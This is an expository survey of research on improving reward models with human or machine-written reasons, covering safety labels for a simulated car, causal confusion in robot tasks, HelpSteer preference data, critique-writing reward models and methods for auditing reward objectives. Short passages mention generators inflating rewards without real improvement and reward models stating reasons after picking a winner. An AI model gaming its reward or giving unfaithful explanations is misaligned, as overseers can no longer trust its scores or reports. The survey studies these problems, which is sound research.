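To find out whether a principal has a minimum standard, one can ask after each choice whether safety was the reason. Researchers have trained simulated cars and robots with questions like this and compared the results with training on choices alone. The agents trained with reasons usually behaved more safely or coped better with new conditions. It is less clear that the reasons taught them how much weight people give each objective, because adding reasons also changes how the reward model learns.

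### Warning an agent about deadly moves

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your Agent*, tested the idea on a small grid where an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal and dies if it steps into the water. Before many of its moves, the agent proposes two actions and asks a person which is better. In the baseline method, Parenting, the person only chooses. In the new method, the person also warns the agent if at least one of the actions leads into the water. Without the warning, the agent can't tell whether the person rejected an action because it was deadly or because it was slow.

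A program answered the agent's questions in 1,000 simulated runs per method. The average number of deaths before the agent learned the best route was 0.07 with choices alone, 0.04 with warnings, and 0.02 when a warning also led the agent to ask about other moves it could have made. The difference between the first and third methods was statistically significant (p < 0.00001), but the researchers report no test for the effect of warnings alone. Warnings alone also increased the average number of questions before a move from 26 to 31, while the third method averaged 26.

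Eight people then used the full method to train a small mobile robot, taking about five minutes on average. That trial measured only time and had no comparison group, so all the evidence for greater safety comes from the simulated answers.

### Reasons as stronger labels

The same group's later method, DROPJ, uses reasons to train a reward model. The task is a racing game in which a car should cover as much track as possible without driving on the grass. The system first learns a simulator from 600 recorded drives. A person drives in this simulator for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and then compares pairs of short clips from those drives. For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe and gives a preference only if both are, because a safe clip automatically ranks above an unsafe one.

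As mentioned earlier, a preference for the first clip might count as 1 if the second is unsafe and as 0.75 otherwise. This label, μ, is the probability of preferring the first clip that the reward model should predict. Let Δ be the first clip's total reward minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability is p = σ(Δ), and training minimises

−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

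The slope of this expression with respect to Δ is p − μ, so the minimum is where p = μ. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the preferred clip leads by ln 3, or about 1.10 points. If it already leads by 2 points, training on that pair reduces the lead. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so a safety reason works like a margin with no upper limit. Suppose training stops when safe clips lead unsafe ones by 5 points, while better driving on the road usually produces a lead of about 1.1. The learned reward then behaves much like a veto, because better driving can't make up for touching the grass.

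Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safety, but their proof shows something weaker. At p = 0.5, where the model favours neither option, a safety label pulls on p twice as hard as an ordinary label (0.5 against 0.25). At p = 0.9, the ordinary label pulls harder (0.15 against 0.10), moving p back towards 0.75. The proof gives good reason to expect safer behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

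Training on choices alone normally gives every clear preference a label of 1. DROPJ keeps that label for safety preferences and weakens the others by lowering their label to 0.75.

The designers choose these numbers, and people's answers can't change them. Two people may disagree about whether a brief touch of grass is trivial or a disaster, but if they agree about which clips are unsafe and which safe clips are better, they give identical answers and get the same reward model. Neither can say that they would accept one wheel on the grass for a much faster lap, because they never get to choose between a safe clip and an unsafe one.

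### Safety gained and distance lost

*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, an earlier account of DROPJ by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, gives results for sixteen combinations of the two labels. The table shows four of them, each with 500 comparisons. The return is 10 points for each new patch of track, minus 1 for each step on the grass or kerb.

| Label for safety preferences | Label for other preferences | Average return | Share of steps on grass |
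|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1,014 | 19.2% |
| 0.75 | 1 | −689 | 78.8% |

The first row is equivalent to learning from preferences alone. Using the safety reasons (second row) kept the car off the grass but reduced the return by about 13%, because the car slowed down for corners. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02 for grass and p = 0.006 for return). The tests are based on 10 drives per model on random tracks, so they measure variation between drives, not between people. The researchers compared the best model from each method, chosen by return and grass rate.

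In the third row, every clear preference has the same label, so the model can't use the reason to tell them apart. The car did much worse than when every clear preference was labelled 1, although both sets of labels favoured the same clips. This may be because labels of 0.75 conflict with one another. If clip A beats B by 1.10 and B beats C by 1.10, then A must beat C by 2.20, but the label for A and C also sets the target at 1.10.

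The strength of the labels therefore has a large effect, but it can't explain the whole improvement. The last row swaps the two labels used in the second row, and the car spent most of its time on the grass. Weakening some labels helped only when they were the right ones, and the safety answers showed which those were. How well the car drives also depends heavily on the two numbers the designer chooses.

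The safety questions added little work. An average comparison took 7.9 seconds with them and 7.4 without.

A second person answered the same set of 600 comparisons. Where both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the pairs that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The model trained on the second person's answers had a return of 2,086 and never touched the grass, so the result doesn't depend on one labeller. But both people followed a protocol that specified, for example, that covering more distance was better, so their agreement is little evidence of how well the method would capture different people's own priorities.

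These disagreement rates suggest another reason the lower label might help. If a label is read as the chance that someone else would give the same answer, the right labels here would be about 0.98 for safety and 0.77 for the rest, close to the ones the designers chose. DROPJ may work partly because it treats the less reliable preferences as less certain. Consistent with this, it held up much better than the ordinary method when the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they corrupted the answers about unsafe clips instead, every method failed, and DROPJ did so when more than about 15% of those answers were wrong.

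Kazantzidis and colleagues then added potholes and other cars, and let people name grass, a pothole or a car as the reason. If several applied, the most serious one determined the label. With potholes but no other cars, lowering the ordinary label to 0.75 improved both safety and the return, because a car that avoids potholes doesn't get stuck in them. With other cars as well, the benefit was no longer clear, since the car had fewer collisions but hit more potholes and spent more time on the grass. The researchers think the car was also learning safety from ordinary preferences here, because people disliked clips in which it was heading towards an obstacle it had not yet hit.

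The labels also don't work as independent weights. Reducing the label for collisions from 1 to 0.98 led to more collisions, as expected, but the car also hit more potholes because the collisions pushed it into them. Even this small change matters in the formula, since a label of 0.98 sets a target difference of 3.89, while a label of 1 sets no finite target.

### Causal confusion

Robots can also learn the wrong objective from accurate choices. Suppose someone who cares about size always prefers to see a robot arm pick up a large red box instead of a small blue one. A reward model that has learned "red is good" fits every choice, but it later scores a small red box higher than a large blue one. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the model relies on a feature that accompanied the preferred option but did not cause the preference. The same problem arises when a foundation's proposals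 always have equal scores for speed and low cost, except that here the conditions later change and expose the mistake.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses written reasons to prevent it. In its method, ReCouPLe, a language model turns the reason into a vector (a list of numbers) ψ and the task description into another vector θ. Both vectors stay fixed during training. A separate network learns to turn each clip τ into a vector φ(τ) of the same length, and the clip's reward is φ(τ)·θ.

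The method then splits the clip's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

This also splits the reward into a part explained by the reason, φ∥·θ, and a remainder, φ⊥·θ. As an invented example, suppose ψ is (1, 0) and θ is (1, 1). A clip with a large red box has the vector (3, 2), so its reward is 5, with 3 from the reason's direction and 2 from the remainder. A clip with a small blue box has the vector (1, 0), so its reward is 1, all from the reason's direction. The large box's reward is 4 points higher, but only half of that difference comes from the part the reason explains.

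Training pushes the network to predict the preference from the part in the reason's direction alone. A stricter version of the method, ReCouPLe-EC, also adds a penalty for any difference between the remainders, which in this example is (2 − 0)² = 4. A looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the difference in the reason's direction to be larger than the difference in the remainders. Both versions limit how much of the total reward can come from the reason's direction, so that the network doesn't move all of it there.

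The calculation doesn't determine what the network stores in the reason's direction. If large boxes were always red, the network could store redness there and still satisfy every condition. Hwang and colleagues therefore train it on several tasks at once. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up and blue when the robot has to place it in a bin, but the reason is "the cube is larger" in both tasks. A direction that stood for redness would give the right answer in one task and the wrong answer in the other.

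### Swapping the colours

The first tests used 1,000 comparisons per task in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. A program supplied all the preferences and reasons. After training, the researchers swapped the colours of the cubes and measured how often each reward model still preferred the correct clip. The table shows averages over three training runs on two tasks, for models that received the colours and sizes as numbers.

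| Model | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Choices from one task | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Choices from both tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Choices and reasons, simpler method | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 80.7% |

Hwang and colleagues claim gains of up to 1.5 times in reward accuracy. Their result for picking up fits that figure when compared with the model trained on one task (82.0% against 54.0%). The gain is about 1.4 times over a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons, and the looser version of the method hardly improves on that model.

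With four tasks, the advantage nearly disappears. Average accuracy after the colour swap was about 86% without reasons and 88% with ReCouPLe-EC. The more varied choices had already mostly separated size from colour, as more varied decisions did for the foundation. Reasons helped much more when the models worked from images. For picking up with the colours swapped, reasons raised accuracy from 16.7% to 70.7% with two tasks and from 53.3% to 96.0% with four. The 16.7% accuracy is far below chance, which suggests that the model trained without reasons had learned to choose by colour.

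The simpler method in the table, adapted from Peng and colleagues' feature preferences, also trains on the reasons but doesn't split the reward. It barely improved on choices alone. ReCouPLe's gain depends largely on its condition on the remainders, which requires that nothing except the reason explain the preference. When this condition was removed, average accuracy with two tasks fell from about 87% to 73%, close to the 71% achieved without reasons.

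The reasons in these tests probably gave the models no new information about the principal. The reason was the same sentence every time, and every model, including those trained without reasons, received a task description that already mentioned the larger cube. At most, the reason singled out size as the part of the description that mattered.

When only 25% of the comparisons came with a reason, ReCouPLe-EC still reached 78.3% on picking up and 94.0% on placing. With 50%, it reached 76.7% and 94.7%. The slightly lower score on picking up with more reasons suggests that differences of a few points are within the noise. Needing reasons for only a quarter of comparisons would greatly reduce the number people have to collect, and Zaidan and colleagues had found something similar when they highlighted only half of their film reviews. But a model trained on "the cube is larger" 250 times learns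 little from another repetition, so the reduction may be smaller when people give many different reasons.

### Varied reasons and a new task

Another set of tests used reasons that varied from one comparison to the next. Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks, defines its rewards as weighted sums of components such as gripping an object or moving it towards a goal. Hwang and colleagues used these weights to simulate a person who explains each choice. If clip A beats clip B, component j contributes

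Δⱼ = wⱼ(fⱼ(A) − fⱼ(B))

to the difference, where fⱼ is its score. The program names component j with a probability proportional to exp(Δⱼ), so it usually gives a reason that contributed a lot but sometimes gives a minor one. Unlike Basu and colleagues' formula, this one takes account of the direction of the difference, so a component that counted against the choice is an unlikely reason for it.

The researchers trained the models on 2,000 comparisons for each of three tasks and tested them on a fourth, in which the robot picks up a puck and places it on a goal. The reward model trained without reasons ranked the correct clip higher 54.7% of the time, compared with 66.3% for ReCouPLe-EC and 62.7% for ReCouPLe-IC. The test had only 100 pairs of clips, so the sampling error on a single run's score is about 5 percentage points. On one of the training tasks, pushing the puck around a wall, both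 ReCouPLe versions did worse than the model trained without reasons (84.3% and 82.3% against 89.3%).

Hwang and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train robots on the new task. They report that these robots performed up to twice as well as robots trained with the baseline rewards.

The gains were larger when the background colour was misleading. In training, the better clips of one task always had a blue floor and the worse ones a grey floor, and the other task had the reverse. With the floors swapped, the model trained on both tasks without reasons was right 36.7% and 22.7% of the time on the two tasks, while ReCouPLe-IC was right 79.3% and 90.0% of the time. ReCouPLe-IC also did better than the strict version, perhaps because the clips differed in many ways that a single reason didn't cover, and the strict version penalises all those differences.

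These results come from a simulated person whose reasons were always relevant to the choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect, and they have not tested the method with people.

### Finding the moment a reason refers to

Real explanations often refer to one part of a clip. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) introduced an early method for using them. People watch two clips of a robot moving among pedestrians, choose one, and can explain their choice in their own words. A language model compares the explanation with a list of features and identifies which ones the person mentioned, whether the person approved of the robot's behaviour on each, and whether the feature's value was high or low.

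The system then searches the preferred clip for the stretch where that feature was highest or lowest. Training raises the reward for that stretch if the person approved and lowers it if they disapproved. This adds information that a comparison of whole clips lacks, because a preference for a 20-second clip doesn't show which second led to it. The contrast examples used for film reviews also identified the relevant part, but people highlighted that part themselves.

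The method can lose part of a person's explanation. In one of the researchers' examples, a person wrote that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall" and moved more slowly. The system recorded the remarks about humans and speed but not the one about the wall, because its list contained only distance to the goal, distance to humans and speed. The search also has to choose a single stretch of the clip for each feature, even when the person was describing the robot's speed throughout. Holk and colleagues tested the method in simulation and in a user study, and report that it was effective.

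### Choosing reasons from a list

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had human annotators compare routes for a simulated off-road robot steering around obstacles to a goal. The annotators made 350 comparisons and tagged their choices with reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A small neural network then learned to predict both the choices and the tags.

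The tags can affect the reward only through the network's hidden layer, which the two predictions share. If someone chooses a route for its clearance, training makes the network more likely to represent clearance, but the reward doesn't have to rise with clearance. The stated reason therefore constrains the reward less than it does in ReCouPLe or in an SVM with contrast examples.

The researchers trained robots to maximise the ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned human reward. They also tested regularisation, which uses no information from people and penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps. Three annotators compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced each one.

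| Training of the human reward | Success (0.1) | Annotators' choice (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Annotators' choice (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Annotators chose the robot's route much more often when it learned from reasons as well as choices than when it learned from choices alone. But regularisation increased this rate at least as much, and adding reasons to regularisation made the annotators' ratings very slightly worse. Adding reasons also raised success by about 3 points in one case and lowered it by about 8 in the other. The standard deviations range from 0 to 7 points for success and from 4 to 8 for the annotators' choices, so these results suggest little separate benefit from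 reasons.

Learning to predict the tags may itself act as regularisation, because it stops the hidden layer from fitting the quirks of 315 training comparisons. There is one sign that the tags did more. Robots trained with choices, regularisation and tags kept further from obstacles than those trained without the tags, by 0.19 units in one case and 0.13 in the other. Clearance was one of the reasons people could choose, so any new information from the tags should show up there. However, the first difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and Nayak and colleagues evaluated the robots on only four scenes.

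### Do these reasons reveal the principal's weights?

By the earlier test, DROPJ's safety answers add no information about the weights, because people with different weights would give the same answers. The reward model does learn from them which situations people consider unsafe, and the experiment with reversed labels suggests that this information was necessary for the gain.

The Meta-World reasons do pass, because the program chose them according to the weights, but the weights may still not explain the improvement on the new task. The language model gives similar vectors to reasons with similar meanings, so what is learned about lifting a puck over a wall can carry over to lifting it when there is no wall. In the cube tests, replacing the single reason with 16 different wordings raised the accuracy of ReCouPLe-EC on picking up from 82.0% to 86.7%. The language model evidently represented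 the sentences as having much the same meaning, which is useful but reflects knowledge of English rather than knowledge of the principal.

Shuffling the reasons among the comparisons would help separate these explanations. The reward model would train on the same sentences or tags with the same method, but the reasons would no longer match the choices. Any remaining gain would have to come from something other than the information in each reason about its choice. Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Nayak and colleagues report such a test. In the cube experiments with a single reason, the whole gain would remain after shuffling because every comparison had the same sentence.

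## What do justifications add to reward models for language models?

People who compare answers for language-model training often record more than which answer they prefer, but training usually discards everything except the preference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips that stay within 100 characters and mention playing in advance to relieve stress. An annotator preferred answer B to answer A and gave four reasons: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B didn't mention playing in advance.

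The fourth reason counts against the preferred answer, so the annotator evidently gave A's three faults more weight in total than B's one. The label "B is better" would have been the same if the annotator had preferred B just for its emojis. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raises B's score relative to A's, but the label doesn't determine which difference between the answers should raise it.

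Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the same pair to two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, and both chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the annotator's four, while o3-mini pointed to the emojis and layout and matched none of them.

Lambert's *Preference Data* mentions Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and doesn't need a second answer to the same prompt. Such a vote depends on the user's threshold for approval, and it also has more possible causes than a comparison does. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same request, so a sensible choice must come from some difference between them. A thumbs down may come from anything about the answer, or from a request that no answer could have satisfied.

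### Strength of preference

Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert notes that some early projects used an eight-point scale for this, then reduced the result to a yes-or-no signal for training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested two ways of keeping it. Let r₁ be the score of the chosen answer and r₂ the score of the rejected one. Let m be 1 if the chosen answer is slightly better, 2 if it is better and 3 if it is much better. The three losses are

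- regular: −log σ(r₁ − r₂)
- margin: −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(r₁ − r₂)

The margin loss resembles the SVM's constraint on a comparison, except that the required lead varies with the annotator's rating. When the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, the regular loss pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.12, whatever the rating. The margin loss pushes with a strength of 0.27 if the annotator rated the answer slightly better and 0.73 if much better. The scaled loss pushes with strengths of 0.12 and 0.36, which has the same effect as including each "much better" pair three times in the training data.

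The researchers tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score a good answer above a worse one. The regular and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. Recording preference strength therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but only with the scaled loss.

The strength of a preference can help recover weights if each pair differs in only one respect. If an annotator calls an answer much better when only its accuracy improves, and slightly better when only its tone does, then accuracy matters more for differences of that size. But most pairs differ in many respects, and "much better" applies to the whole difference. If the annotator had called B much better than A, the higher m would have increased the credit for B's emojis as well as for naming the product.

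### Training on the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference

HelpSteer2-Preference was, according to its creators, the first openly released general dataset of comparisons with reasons written by people. Annotators read a prompt and two answers, rated each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then stated a preference and justified it in writing. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

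Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements, averaged them, and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. For training, they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised the agreement score (weighted kappa) from 0.489 to 0.878.

The filtering makes sense for training a reward model, but it removes some of the best evidence about weights. People may disagree about a pair because it is a close call, which is the kind of case that constrains the weights most, or because one cares more about accuracy and another about tone. The remaining labels describe a composite principal only where its members agree. The researchers also excluded judgements that neither answer was valid, the only judgements in the preference data that showed where anyone's threshold lay.

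To test whether justifications help, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to read two answers and write the justification a human gave, ending with a statement of which answer was better. They compared this with training the same model to write less. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and its four categories.

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
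|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and preference | 88.1% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Statement of preference only | 88.4% | 96.4% | 78.7% | 93.4% | 85.3% |
| "1" or "2" only | 90.0% | 96.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |

Training on the reasons lowered overall accuracy by about 2 points, and all three versions did worse than the ordinary reward model with the scaled loss. The researchers suggest that a model can learn why an answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. They add that they had few examples and that a larger or more structured set of reasons might give a different result.

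Reasons lowered accuracy by 6 points on mathematics and coding but raised it by 2.2 points on hard chat, which the researchers consider closest to their training data. The training method may also have contributed to the overall loss. It rewards the model for reproducing every word of a justification, so most of the training goes into imitating how annotators write. With the film reviews, by contrast, a highlight directly constrained the classifier's weights.

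### Rewarding a model for giving the same reasons as people

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor dataset, which is much larger. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed to its 40,476 comparisons, which include science, programming and 13 languages besides English. Each annotator wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words and was not allowed to use a language model. The main experiments do not compare training with and without these justifications, but Wang, Liu and colleagues later made that comparison using the same data.

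Their method doesn't ask the model to imitate the text. A language model first splits each human justification into separate points, such as "A exceeds 100 characters", and discards vague praise. The reward model then reads a pair of answers, lists its own reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. Another language model matches the two lists, and each reason can match only one other. The score for the reasons is the average precision:

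AP = (sum of the precision at each matching position) / (number of human reasons)

Suppose the annotator gave four reasons, and the first and third reasons on the model's list match two of them. The precision is 1/1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so the score is (1 + 0.67)/4, or about 0.42. If the matches had been fourth and fifth on the list, the score would have been (0.25 + 0.4)/4, or about 0.16. The training reward equals this score if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the reward for a correct verdict with no matching reasons is also 0.

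The researchers trained two models this way and two otherwise identical models on the verdict alone. They tested all four on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones in different styles, and on JudgeBench, which covers difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model and test | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
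| 14 billion parameters, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion parameters, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| 30 billion parameters, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

This is the best direct evidence that human reasons can improve a language reward model. A language model trained with the larger reward model also improved. Its score rose from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing and from 19.1% to 21.2% on other hard prompts, though the confidence intervals overlap for the second result.

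Training on verdicts alone made the model's stated reasons worse. The share of human reasons that the model recovered fell from 25% before training to 21%, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the model's points praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18% before training, but almost none did when reasons were also rewarded. Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

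It is less clear that the model learned the annotators' weights. Both tests mostly measure whether a model can identify the correct answer, so it can do better by checking the answers more carefully. The human reasons may have taught it to count characters and trace code, which is useful whatever weight a person gives to accuracy. The matching score measures whether the model found the same considerations as the human list, which doesn't rank them. In the advertisement example, a model could match all four points without learning how many missing phrases are as bad as a missing product name.

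The contrast with HelpSteer2-Preference has several possible explanations, because the later study used more data, newer models, different tests and a different method. Together, the two studies show that whether reasons help can depend on how training uses them.

### Reasons written by a language model

Human-written reasons cost money, so many researchers ask a language model to write them. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) show a language model the prompt, both answers and the human choice from an ordinary comparison, and ask it why the chosen answer was better. They add the explanation to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

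In DPO, an answer's score is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training produces answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the original model. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the new loss is

−[log σ(s₁ − s₂) + γ log π(reason | prompt, both answers, choice)]

The first term is the usual comparison loss. The second, weighted by γ, rewards the model for producing the explanation. As with the tags in the off-road robot experiment, the explanation affects the answers only because both tasks train the same network.

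Just and colleagues report that their method needed up to three times less data than ordinary DPO. With equal data, it won 8% to 9% more comparisons against the model they started from. It was also less prone to long-winded answers. Explanations from models with at most 8 billion parameters were good enough.

Like the clerk's acceptance letters, these explanations contain no new observation of the principal, because the language model writes them from only the case and the choice. Just and colleagues prove that informative reasons can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. But they measure how informative a reason is by how much it reveals about the choice, and a writer who already knows the choice can easily reveal it.

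The explanations add general information that the language model has learned about why people tend to prefer things. Given that B won the advertisement comparison, a language model might attribute the result to the 100-character limit, because most people who set a limit want others to respect it. This assumption would help with a typical principal but mislead with a designer who didn't mind the length and wanted emojis. A thousand explanations based on the same assumption would not provide as much evidence as a thousand observations of that designer.

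Just and colleagues found that when the explanations mentioned conciseness, the trained model's answers became significantly shorter. Whoever writes the instructions for the explanations can therefore add weight to an objective that the annotators never mentioned.

Some researchers filter the explanations first. *RationalRewards* (2026), which concerns generated images, has three steps.

1. A model that knows which image people preferred writes an explanation covering several dimensions of quality.
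2. The researchers keep only the explanations that are consistent with the known preference when used to predict it.
3. They train a smaller model to write such explanations and scores without being told the preference.

The resulting model's reward rose with image quality throughout training, whereas generators often learn to raise a reward without improving their images. *RationalRewards* attributes this to the need to justify each score, which makes scores harder to inflate without visible evidence. The filter removes explanations that don't support the choice, but it can't identify the true one among several that do. For example, "B is within the limit" and "B has livelier formatting" both support choosing B.

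*GRAM-R²* (2025) uses the approach on a larger scale. A model trained on about 40,500 comparisons with reasons writes reasons for a million more that have only labels. In the comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the resulting reward model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, only slightly below their larger model trained on human reasons. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who wrote the reasons.

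The training method also matters when a machine writes the reasons. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found only one method that consistently did better on language-understanding tasks than training on labels alone. That method balanced learning the labels against learning the reasons.

### Reward models that write a critique first

A reward model can also write reasons each time it judges an answer. *Think Twice* (2025) describes a family of such models that write a short critique before giving a score, some of which choose their own criteria for each question. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), the designers supply the criteria. Their instructions tell the model to consider how well each answer follows the request and how helpful, accurate, harmless and detailed it is, and to ignore the answers' order and length. The model then reasons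 at length before its verdict and decides in each case how much each of these objectives counts.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and a critique-writing one on all of HelpSteer3-Preference. The ordinary model scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, and the critique-writing model scored 82.7% and 75.1%. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques per answer raised the critique-writing model's results to 84.0% and 78.6%. Even a single critique takes more than a hundred times as much computing as an ordinary score, which they consider impractical for most reinforcement learning.

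The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique, because the method failed with the language model used for the ordinary reward model and the researchers switched to one already trained to reason. Critiques also didn't reduce the influence of style. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one, the critique-writing model scored 71.2% and the ordinary one 71.9%. When both were trained only on the multilingual data, the critique-writing model scored 75.1% and the ordinary one 80.0%.

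A critique is a stated reason, and it can be as unrelated to the verdict as a person's explanation of a choice they did not make. One-sided praise became more common under training on verdicts alone, which is a warning sign. Wang, Liu and colleagues think their model often picked a winner first and then praised it.

### Ratings and rubrics

Developers can also make the weights explicit. If annotators rate each answer on several attributes, developers can train a reward model to predict each rating, then combine the predictions in a weighted sum. The ratings give a score on each objective, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

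HelpSteer2-Preference contains ratings and choices for the same answers, so an analyst could estimate the weights by logistic regression instead of choosing them. But differences in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference, so the helpfulness rating is close to an overall verdict, and including it would leave little for correctness or verbosity to explain. The other ratings may not be independent either, because someone who likes an answer may rate everything about it more highly, as in the experiment with the warm and cold teacher.

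The separate ratings didn't improve prediction. A model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4% on RewardBench, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%. Using a single rating also avoids having to combine conflicting attributes, but it doesn't show the trade-offs annotators make when judging helpfulness.

A weighted rubric lists the criteria and how much each counts, and a language model scores each answer on every criterion. The developer chooses the weights and so knows them exactly, but the principal might have chosen different ones. Any minimum standard also needs its own rule, as it did for the medical charity.

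### Recovering a weighted list with Obj-Disco

Most existing reward models have no such list. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to recover one with a method called Obj-Disco. The method requires the reward model and copies of a language model saved at intervals during training on that reward, and it builds the list one objective at a time.

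1. It predicts the reward from the objectives found so far, and picks prompts where the predictions are furthest from the true reward.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes objectives in words, such as "increase response length".
3. Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 1 on each proposal. The method selects the proposal that most improves the prediction of the reward.
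4. Several other language models score the answers using only the description. If their scores roughly agree with the original ones, and the average score follows a smooth trend over training, the objective joins the list.

These steps repeat until the list is long enough. In the simplest version, linear regression then supplies a weight for each objective.

To test a list, the researchers trained a new language model on it. They measured the new model's score under the original reward as a share of the score of a model trained directly on that reward. Obj-Disco exceeded 90% in every setting, including controlled tests where the researchers had built the reward from three known criteria. Neither of the two simpler methods consistently exceeded 90%.

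A share of 90% is weaker evidence about the weights than it may seem, because the share depends on where the reward scale has its zero, and Bradley–Terry training leaves that arbitrary. If the two models score 9 and 10, the share is 90%, but adding 90 to every score makes it 99%. Different weights can also lead to the same behaviour, as they did for the optimiser with 10 points to allocate.

Chen and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In the first, participants saw an answer from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four other answers. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the better of the two simpler methods and 20.6% for the untrained model. In the second, participants saw example answers chosen to illustrate an objective and tried to identify it from four descriptions. They succeeded 39.9%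 of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were chosen at random.

In one run on a reward model intended to encourage helpfulness, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. Across 34 runs, it found at least one undesirable objective 58.8% of the time. Checking a fixed list of 15 objectives did so 44.1% of the time, and asking a language model once for a complete list never did. A single run could easily miss the problem, so an auditor should run Obj-Disco more than once.

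The small weight on permissiveness may still do harm, because an optimiser will pursue a low-weight objective if it can easily raise it without lowering the others much. The list also describes the reward model, not the people who trained it, so it can't show whether annotators wanted more permissive answers or preferred detailed ones that happened to be permissive. If annotators had recorded their reasons when choosing, those reasons could help settle the question.

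### Checking an explanation by editing the answer

An explanation of a reward model is easier to test than a person's explanation, because researchers can change an answer and score it again as often as they like. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a model that explains reward models. Given two answers, the explainer names a behaviour that may have earned one of them the higher score, such as breaking a solution into steps. An editing model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

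The second edit is a contrast example, like the film reviews without their highlighted passages. Zaidan et al. assumed that removing the evidence should matter and trained the classifier accordingly, whereas He et al. measure whether removing it affects a model that is already trained. They then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

Across three reward models and three versions of the trained explainer, 38% to 48% of the explainer's explanations passed the test in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. The trained explainer's explanations predicted which answer the reward model preferred 82% to 92% of the time, so many fitted the choice without passing the test of having caused it. Some failures may come from clumsy edits. The test also checks only the direction of each change, so it doesn't yield weights.

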